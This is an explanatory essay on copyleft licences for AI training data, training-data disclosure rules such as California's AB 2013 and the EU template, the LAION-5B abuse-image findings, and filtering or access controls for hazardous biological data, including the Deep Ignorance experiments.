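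If Wikipedia's editors reserved their rights and allowed training only for open models, a start-up that publishes its models anyway could train on Wikipedia at little extra cost. A company with a closed model would have to publish it or leave Wikipedia out of its training data. Research organisations could ignore the condition under the EU's exception for scientific research.

Luth points out that Wikipedia's editors keep the rights in what they write, and EU law gives the rights holder the power to opt out. The Wikimedia Foundation therefore cannot simply opt out for them, and it is unclear who could sue. Wikipedia might have to ask each editor, as OpenStreetMap once asked its mappers.

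The strategy also depends on copyright law in other countries. Reserving rights has little effect on a developer that trains in the United States if judges there decide that training is fair use. The EU's AI Act helps somewhat, because its rules on opt-outs also apply to models trained elsewhere.

Creative Commons has stayed closer to the first policy. In its 2025 guidance, it explains that even where training requires permission, share-alike applies to a model or its output only if that model or output counts as an adaptation. It has not written a new licence requiring models trained on licensed works to be open.

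In June 2025, Creative Commons proposed "CC signals", machine-readable statements that tell developers what a creator expects in return for training. A creator can ask for credit alone, or for credit plus support for the creator, support for the wider commons, or an open model. Creative Commons hopes these requests will become a norm, as citation is among academics. But they aren't licence conditions, so a developer that doesn't need permission to train on the work can ignore them. The levy that Creative Commons now proposes in Europe would be harder to avoid, but it wouldn't require anyone to open a model.

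### A licence written for training

In *The case for contextual copyleft*, Shanklin, Hine and colleagues (2026) propose the Contextual Copyleft AI licence for open-source code, which would extend its obligations to any generative model trained on that code. They expect the licence to give programmers more control, encourage open models and reduce open-washing, the practice of advertising a model as open while withholding important parts of it.

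With such a condition, the calendar programmer might not have to prove that the model contains any of the program, because the developer would have agreed to open the model in return for permission to train. However, where the developer can train without permission, the new licence has the same weakness as the GPL.

Shanklin and colleagues assess the licence's legal feasibility, the policy reasons for it, and its benefits and risks in AI compared with ordinary software. Because they recognise that open AI carries a higher risk, especially of misuse, they consider the licence viable only alongside strong AI regulation.

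Any licence of this kind also has to define an open model. Publishing the parameters lets others run and fine-tune a model, but not rebuild it. The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source software licences, adopted a definition in 2024 that also requires the training code and detailed information about the data. The definition does not require developers to release all the data, which may include works they have no right to publish.

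### Conflicting licences and tiny shares

A stricter share-alike rule could make incompatible licences a problem for models as well as datasets. The Linux kernel is available only under version 2 of the GPL, which is incompatible with Wikipedia's Creative Commons licence. If a model counted as an adaptation of both the kernel and Wikipedia, nobody could release it without breaking one of the two licences.

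This would hurt open developers most, since a company that keeps its model on a server may not be distributing it. New licences could avoid the conflict by accepting any licence on an agreed list of open licences. But existing code and text would keep their current terms unless each of their many authors agreed to a change.

Another objection is that a tiny part of the data could determine the licence terms of the whole model. Suppose a model learns from ten trillion tokens and the calendar program accounts for 50,000 of them, or one in 200 million. Under a strict training licence, the program's author could demand that the developer open the entire model. Copyleft can have a similar effect in ordinary software, where a small GPL component may determine the terms of a large program. But a company that finds such a component in its product can usually replace it, which is much cheaper than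 retraining a model.

A minimum share would prevent this, but 1 per cent of the training data would be 100 billion tokens, far more than any programmer writes. The rule would therefore have to count all share-alike material together, and a developer could avoid it by staying just below the limit.

### What developers lose by excluding copyleft

Developers can also leave copyleft works out of their training data. If GPL code would add $3 million to a model's earnings and opening the model would cost $200 million in sales, a company will exclude the code. That would satisfy programmers who only want to keep their work out of closed models, but it would not lead to more open models.

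Evidence from coding models suggests that excluding copyleft code can have little effect on performance. In 2022 BigCode, a research collaboration, released The Stack, about three terabytes of permissively licensed code with GPL code left out. Small models trained on this collection matched the published results of earlier models on two standard programming tests. The tests consist of short exercises, though, and do not measure how well a model could work on the Linux kernel without training on its GPL code.

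Researchers from EleutherAI, the University of Toronto and other institutions tested a much broader exclusion with the Common Pile, which they released in June 2025. It contains eight terabytes of text from 30 sources that is out of copyright or openly licensed. The researchers accepted share-alike text such as Wikipedia, but for software they chose code under permissive licences. They excluded works whose licences forbid commercial use or adaptation.

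They then trained Comma, a language model with seven billion parameters, on one trillion tokens of this material. The table compares it with the same-size version of Meta's first LLaMA model, which was trained on a similar amount of mostly unlicensed text. The figures are rounded percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Comma | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| School and university subjects (MMLU) | 42 | 35 |
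| Short programming tasks, within ten attempts (HumanEval) | 37 | 20 |
| Choosing how an everyday scene continues (HellaSwag) | 63 | 76 |
| Practical knowledge of physical objects (PIQA) | 71 | 77 |

Comma did better on academic knowledge and code but worse on everyday situations. Its training data includes many scientific papers and legal documents, but relatively little of the informal writing about hobbies and daily life that is common on the web.

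Comma matched LLaMA, a model from early 2023, but was not competitive with the models of 2025. Qwen3, a Chinese model of similar size that learned from 36 trillion tokens, did far better on most tests. That gap reflects the amount of training more than the licences, but open collections have trouble supplying that much text. For a version of Comma trained on two trillion tokens, the researchers had to repeat some sources many times. Common Corpus, another large collection of open and public domain text, contains only about two trillion tokens.

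Developers can partly make up for this with synthetic data. MixtureVitae, a dataset from September 2025, combines permissively licensed text with many generated exercises and worked solutions. In tests with models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, it gave better results than other permissive datasets, and at the largest size it also beat FineWeb-Edu, a widely used selection of educational web pages. It was especially good for mathematics and code. MixtureVitae also includes some material without an open licence that its makers considered low-risk. Synthetic data also does not entirely avoid unlicensed text if the models that generated it were trained on such text.

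Open licence labels can be wrong too. People sometimes upload works they do not own and put an open licence on them, which the Common Pile calls licence laundering. It excludes some existing collections for this reason and uses more than 2,000 YouTube channels selected by hand. Such checks add to the cost of using open material, and a developer that misses a false label is still using the work without its owner's permission.

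In 2025, researchers at EPFL and ETH Zurich trained models with 1.5 billion parameters to measure what developers lose by respecting opt-outs on websites. They found almost no loss of general knowledge, but the models did worse in biomedicine without text from the major publishers. Facts about history or geography appear on many sites, while a medical result may appear in only a few journals. For the same reason, copyleft authors probably have the most bargaining power where their work has no good substitute, as with the source code of the Linux kernel.

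## Open training data and hazardous content

Some supporters of copyleft want developers to publish their training data along with their models. This would help owners find out who has used their works, and help researchers understand why models behave as they do. But some training data are hazardous, meaning that sharing them is illegal or could help someone cause serious harm. A dataset can be partly open, and most people with an interest in training data need much less than the files themselves.

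### From a summary to the full files

California requires relatively little detail. Its law AB 2013 (Civil Code section 3111), in force since January 2026, makes developers of generative AI post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets online. The law lists twelve topics for the summary, including the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic named a specific dataset in its summary. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* mentions publicly available data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, a description that would fit most large language models.

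The summary that the EU's AI Act requires is more specific. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), developers must name the large public datasets they used and the internet domains that supplied the most content. The list must cover the top 10 per cent of domains, or for small companies the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains. A developer that collected pages from a million domains would list 100,000 of them, probably including a national newspaper but not an illustrator's portfolio. The Commission recommends that developers answer owners' questions about unlisted domains but doesn't require it.

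Since August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to fine developers that do not comply, but many public summaries of training data are still poor. That month, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no developer had said which websites it crawled. The lab's later count, *GPAI Training Transparency*, found 80 summaries and 46 models without one. It gives its top grade to Pleias, a French company that trains on open and public domain text, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Pleias has less to lose from disclosure because anyone can already get most of its data.

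The Open Source Initiative's 2024 definition of open-source AI requires more, but only of developers who want to call their models open source. They must provide enough "data information" for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. They have to describe all the training data, explain how they selected and filtered it, and say where to get everything public or for sale. They may withhold data they cannot share, such as medical records.

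Critics wanted developers to release all their training data. The Software Freedom Conservancy, which defends copyleft licences, objected that the definition lets developers call a model open source while withholding what others would need to reproduce it. The Free Software Foundation would call a model free only if its training data were free too, although it accepts that a developer may have good moral reasons to withhold medical records. In *Welcome diverse approaches to training data within a unified Open Source AI*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, one participant compared a data requirement to copyleft, as an older principle applied to a new technology. Defenders of the definition reply that few useful models would qualify if developers had to publish all their training data, because they often have no right to republish it.

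| Rule | What outsiders get | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 2013 | A general description of the datasets | Learn what kinds of data the developer used |
| EU template | Names of large public datasets and the main websites | Judge whether the developer probably used a large site |
| Open Source AI Definition | A full description, the code, and directions to data that are public or for sale | Build a similar model |
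| Full release | All the files | Check individual items and repeat the training |

### How little openness payment needs

Owners can be paid without any of these disclosures. A levy based on revenue, like Open Future's, would not require developers to tell the fund what they trained on. India's proposed licence requires a breakdown by class of work. Paying for each work requires a list of works, but only the collecting society has to see it. American streaming services already report their usage to the Mechanical Licensing Collective every month without publishing their logs.

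Enforcing an opt-out takes more detail, because a photographer has to find out whether a developer used one particular picture. A search tool could let the photographer check this without releasing the dataset. Only researchers who want to repeat the training or study how certain documents affected the model need the files themselves. The case for publishing hazardous data therefore has to rest on the value of that research, not on the need to pay owners.

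### The challenge to California's law

Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025 to block AB 2013. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* sets out xAI's three arguments: that the law compels it to speak, that revealing trade secrets destroys its property, and that the law is too vague. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

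On appeal, xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replies that the company has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish, as Popular AI (2026) reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* The published summaries reveal very little, which supports California's argument but also makes them of little use to owners. At a hearing on 18 November, a judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not ruled by 28 November.

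A broad ruling for xAI on free speech could also endanger laws that make developers disclose safety information, including those in California, New York and Illinois. Transformer thinks a ruling based on trade secrets or vagueness would threaten them less. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief supporting the challenged law, argues that courts should apply a relaxed test to rules requiring accurate information about commercial products.

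Britain does not yet require developers to disclose the copyrighted works they use. Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, asks for a law that would. In August 2026 the government responded that it was still considering what information would help copyright owners and what developers could reasonably provide.

### Abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION, a German non-profit, released the image dataset LAION-5B in March 2022. The dataset contained the web addresses and captions of about 5.85 billion images, but not the images themselves, which developers downloaded from those addresses. Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of the dataset. Because the list was public, artists could search it for their own pictures on the website Have I Been Trained.

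In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset included links to child sexual abuse images. Viewing or keeping such images is generally a crime, so Thiel could not look through them himself. Software narrowed the search to images likely to be explicit. PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool, then compared their digital fingerprints with those of known abuse images, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection helped verify the results. Thiel identified 3,226 suspected cases, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008. The true number was probably higher, because some images had already disappeared from the web and PhotoDNA can detect only known images.

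The suspected cases made up about one entry in 1.8 million, far too few to show up in a public summary. An auditor checking 10,000 random entries would have had about one chance in 180 of finding any. Even with a million entries, the chance would have been 42 per cent. Thiel found the images because the public list made a systematic search possible.

LAION took the dataset offline when the findings came out. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion entries. LAION had removed 2,236 links that matched lists from child protection organisations, including the 1,008 confirmed cases.

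Open access to the dataset made it possible to find the illegal images, but it had also spread them. For about 21 months, anyone who downloaded the whole dataset probably received some of them. LAION could not recall those copies or undo the training of models on them. Thiel recommended that websites stop distributing models derived from Stable Diffusion 1.5, an early version of the image generator, unless those models had suitable safeguards.

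Companies with secret datasets collect images from the same web and may have had the same problem without outsiders knowing. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* reports a proposed class action alleging that xAI used abusive images generated by Grok as further training data. The EU template calls for a description of how developers remove illegal content, but the AI Accountability Lab found that Grok's summary did not mention child abuse material, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether xAI had filtered that material out.

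### Biology models trained without viruses

There is no case for publishing abuse images, so the only difficulty is finding them in the training data. Biological data are harder to handle because data that could help someone make a virus more dangerous can also help vaccine researchers.

Some developers have left such data out. The makers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from all kinds of organisms, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. The makers of the protein model ESM3 excluded viral proteins. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Evo 2 then did poorly on tests about human viruses and that ESM3 did noticeably worse on virus-related tests. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, which accompanies an interview with one of the paper's authors, says the models' desirable abilities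 remained intact.

Evo 2's developers could publish the dataset, code and model because they had excluded human viruses before training. A duty to release training data covers only the data a developer used, so developers can meet it safely by leaving hazardous data out of training. However, this makes the model less useful to researchers who have good reasons to study human viruses.

### The Deep Ignorance experiments

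In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data also works for language models. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, one on unfiltered text and the others on filtered versions.

The filter first searched each document for terms connected with dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. It flagged documents containing at least two of the terms. In the main stage of training, the researchers removed every flagged document, 8.42 per cent of the total. For the final stage, they compared removing every flagged document, which took out 9.36 per cent of the total, with having a small language model check the flagged documents first, which reduced this to 4.96 per cent. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training.

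The researchers measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a public test of fairly harmless knowledge related to biological threats. Someone could get 46 per cent of its multiple-choice questions right by always picking the longest answer, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. They showed no apparent loss of general knowledge or common sense.

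The filtered models also resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training on related text meant to restore the missing knowledge, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand. O'Brien and colleagues call this protection useful but not unbreakable, and think obtaining good data may become an attacker's main obstacle.

The results have other limits. The models were small and less capable than other open models of their size. The test measures factual knowledge, which is only part of what somebody would need to cause harm. A filtered model can still use dangerous information from a search tool. Filtering seems to work less well against general tendencies, such as producing toxic text, than against specific facts.

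The researchers released their models and code but, as a precaution, withheld the documents they had filtered out. Those documents came from a public collection of web pages, so anyone can still read them, but others would have to do the selection themselves. The WMDP paper reports that its datasets and tests cost over $200,000, which gives some idea of what expert selection costs.

### Limiting access to new pathogen data

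One developer's filtering does little good if other developers train on the data it left out. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want governments to control the most dangerous data before developers can access it. They propose five Biosecurity Data Levels.

| Level | Data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All other biological data | Open |
| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
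| 2 | Data on traits such as host range, for viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Verified users |
| 3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility, for viruses likely to infect people | Approved uses, with the data in a secure research environment |
| 4 | Data on variants that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous to people | Screening beforehand and the strictest monitoring |

In a secure research environment, scientists send their code to the data and receive only results that have passed a check. They can train a model there, but the operator may refuse to release its parameters if the training data was highly hazardous. Health researchers in England already use a similar system, OpenSAFELY, to study patients' records, though not for large-scale AI training.

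The plan covers only newly created data, because nobody can withdraw data that is already public. About 1 per cent of data would face restrictions, according to an estimate from The Cognitive Revolution. An independent board would write the rules, which would apply to private companies as well as publicly funded scientists. Researchers would get decisions by a fixed deadline and could appeal them. Bloomfield and colleagues included these guarantees because the committees that control access to human genetic data at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide, and scientists have little chance to challenge their decisions.

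The levels are based on the assumption that the most dangerous data are those linking a virus's genes to its traits, such as how easily it spreads. But some models predict how well viruses will do from genetic sequences alone. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the levels would need revision if models can learn enough from sequences.

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises another concern, that the proposal's exemption for outbreaks could begin too late. Scientists published the new coronavirus's genome in January 2020, and Moderna settled on the sequence for its vaccine within days. The proposal would lift restrictions during a "significant and ongoing" outbreak, but in early January officials had reported only a few dozen cases. An exemption that began as soon as anyone found an unfamiliar virus in a patient would be safer for public health,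 although it would also release some data that turned out not to be needed.

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black et al., 2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed a call to prevent harmful uses of biological AI. The call is still far from being law. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) contrasts the proposal with the White House's Genesis Mission, which aims to speed up discoveries by training AI on huge scientific datasets. American rules from 2025 restrict transfers of large collections of human genetic data to China and several other countries, but do not cover pathogen genetic data.

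Supporters of controls argue that these measures could also help science. In *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, Judd (2026) points out that American biological data sit in many separate, incompatible collections, and proposes a shared framework with managed access. If researchers could search those collections through one system, tighter security might hinder their work less than it seems.

### When share-alike requires release

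A share-alike licence can require someone to release data that a safety rule would require them to withhold. Suppose a health institute merges outbreak records licensed under the ODbL, OpenStreetMap's licence, with restricted data on how mutations affect a virus, and publishes forecasts from the combined database. The ODbL would require the institute to offer that database to the people who receive the forecasts. The restricted data could stay private if the institute kept the two sources as independent databases, but a model that predicts how an outbreak will develop has to be trained on both together.

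A licence that applies to the trained model, like the proposed Contextual Copyleft AI licence, could create the same conflict if the model turned out to be dangerous. The developer could comply by not distributing the model, unless the licence also covered use over a network.

A law against releasing the data would not necessarily excuse the developer from complying with a copyleft licence. If a court order or other obligation prevents someone from meeting the GPL's conditions, they may not distribute the program at all. If a licence for training data had the same clause, a ban on publishing some hazardous files would also prevent the developer from sharing a harmless model trained partly on them.

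New licences could avoid this by letting developers withhold hazardous data while sharing everything else. The Open Source AI Definition already accepts models with some unshareable data. An outside body would still have to define "hazardous", because developers could otherwise apply the word to any data they wanted to keep from competitors.

### When owners cannot refuse

A compulsory licence can let developers use data that its owner had restricted for safety reasons. Suppose a publisher sells a manual on handling dangerous pathogens only to accredited laboratories. Under India's proposal, a developer with lawful access to one copy could train a public chatbot on it. The publisher would receive a royalty but could not refuse, and the royalty would not compensate people harmed if someone misused the chatbot.

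GISAID, a database of virus genomes, shows that the effects of a right over data depend on the kind of right. It started in 2008 with influenza and later collected millions of coronavirus genomes. Users register under their own names, agree to credit the laboratories that supplied the data, and may not pass the data on to people who have not accepted the terms. These terms encourage laboratories to share genomes before publishing their own research. Before GISAID started, Indonesia had stopped sharing bird flu samples because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesia could not afford.

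A compulsory licence for copyrighted works would probably not affect GISAID's terms, because a virus's genome is a fact and not a work of authorship. A licence covering databases could override them. The database licence that EU lawmakers dropped in 1995 would have applied to publicly available databases whose contents nobody could create or obtain independently. That describes many of GISAID's genomes, if a database that requires registration counts as publicly available. Arbitrators might have let GISAID keep its ban on redistributing data as a fair condition, but GISAID could not have refused a commercial user altogether. Competition law is safer in this respect, because it lets an owner argue that it has an objective reason to refuse.

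GISAID's terms were not designed to stop misuse, however. They require users to identify themselves but not to have a legitimate scientific purpose. They also give GISAID a lot of power over researchers. In 2023 it temporarily suspended several scientists who had analysed Chinese data from the Wuhan market linked to early COVID-19 cases. It accused them of breaking its terms, which they denied. The dispute supports the call for independent appeals in the biosecurity proposal.

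An owner's right to refuse is an unreliable safeguard because the owner can also agree to sell. Most of the harm from a misused pathogen dataset would fall on people who have no part in the sale. Calabresi and Melamed's third category, inalienability, suits such data better than an exclusive right or a compulsory licence because it prevents the sale whatever the price.

### Secrecy and safety research

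Keeping training data secret can also make AI less safe. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against misuse of AI for biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Without disclosure, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has removed that data.

O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers had said they filtered harmful content. None gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result, so other developers could not copy a method that worked or avoid one that failed.

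Secret data also make test results harder to trust. A model may answer a safety test's questions correctly because they were in its training data. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) quotes a court brief, which warns that undisclosed data can conceal this problem, along with illegal material. Openness makes further research possible. Because the models from the Deep Ignorance experiments were released, other researchers can compare them and study what the filtering changed.

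These arguments support more disclosure than AB 2013 requires, but not releasing every file. A developer could describe its filter, report how many documents it removed and publish the test results without publishing the documents.

### Exemptions, tiered access, inspectors and hashes

The simplest remedy is to exempt hazardous data from a duty to publish. AB 2013 exempts some kinds of AI system, such as defence systems available only to a federal entity, but not hazardous data. It hardly needs to, because the high-level summary it requires does not reveal the data. A duty of full release would need such an exemption, and the wording would greatly affect how much data it covered. In the Deep Ignorance experiments, exempting every document the keyword search flagged in the final stage would have covered almost twice as much as exempting only those that also failed the second check. Requiring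 developers to report how much they withheld, and why, would make excessive claims easier to notice.

Tiered access lets qualified researchers use data that the public cannot see. For example, researchers must register to download the collection of threat-related biology papers that the Deep Ignorance team obtained. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes a similar approach for biological models, with guidance on deciding who is a legitimate user and verifying their identity. Such checks take time and may favour scientists at famous universities over equally careful ones elsewhere. Secure computers for AI training are also expensive, so Bloomfield and colleagues want public money to build them and user fees to help run them. Tiered access suits pathogen data, which have many legitimate uses, but is a poor way to handle abuse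 images, which AI researchers have no good reason to receive.

Inspection would let an official or independent auditor examine a dataset while keeping it secret, though the public would still have to trust the inspectors. The EU's AI Office can already demand documents and access to models, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). But the European Commission says the office will supervise the public summaries without checking whether developers used specific content. LAION-5B shows why inspectors looking for rare illegal material would need to search the whole dataset instead of taking a sample. They could run their software on the developer's computers to avoid creating another copy that somebody might steal.

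Hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file, could reduce the need for that trust. If a developer published a hash for each file, a photographer could calculate the hash of a picture and look for a match. An ordinary hash changes completely if somebody crops the picture or alters a single word of a text. Fingerprints like PhotoDNA's tolerate small changes but sometimes produce false matches. *California AB 412 (Use of copyrighted material in Generative AI)*, a bill in AGORA that had not become law by April 2026, defines "approximate content fingerprint" for copyrighted material.

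Neither kind of code can identify hazardous material that nobody has catalogued. Publishing codes for known hazardous files is also risky, because people could use them to check whether a filter would recognise a file. Child protection organisations therefore share their lists of abuse image hashes only with approved partners.

A developer could instead publish one hash for its entire dataset when it releases a model. The hash would reveal nothing useful about the contents. If an inspector later examined the files, a matching hash would show that the developer had not changed them since the release, but not that it had used them all in training.
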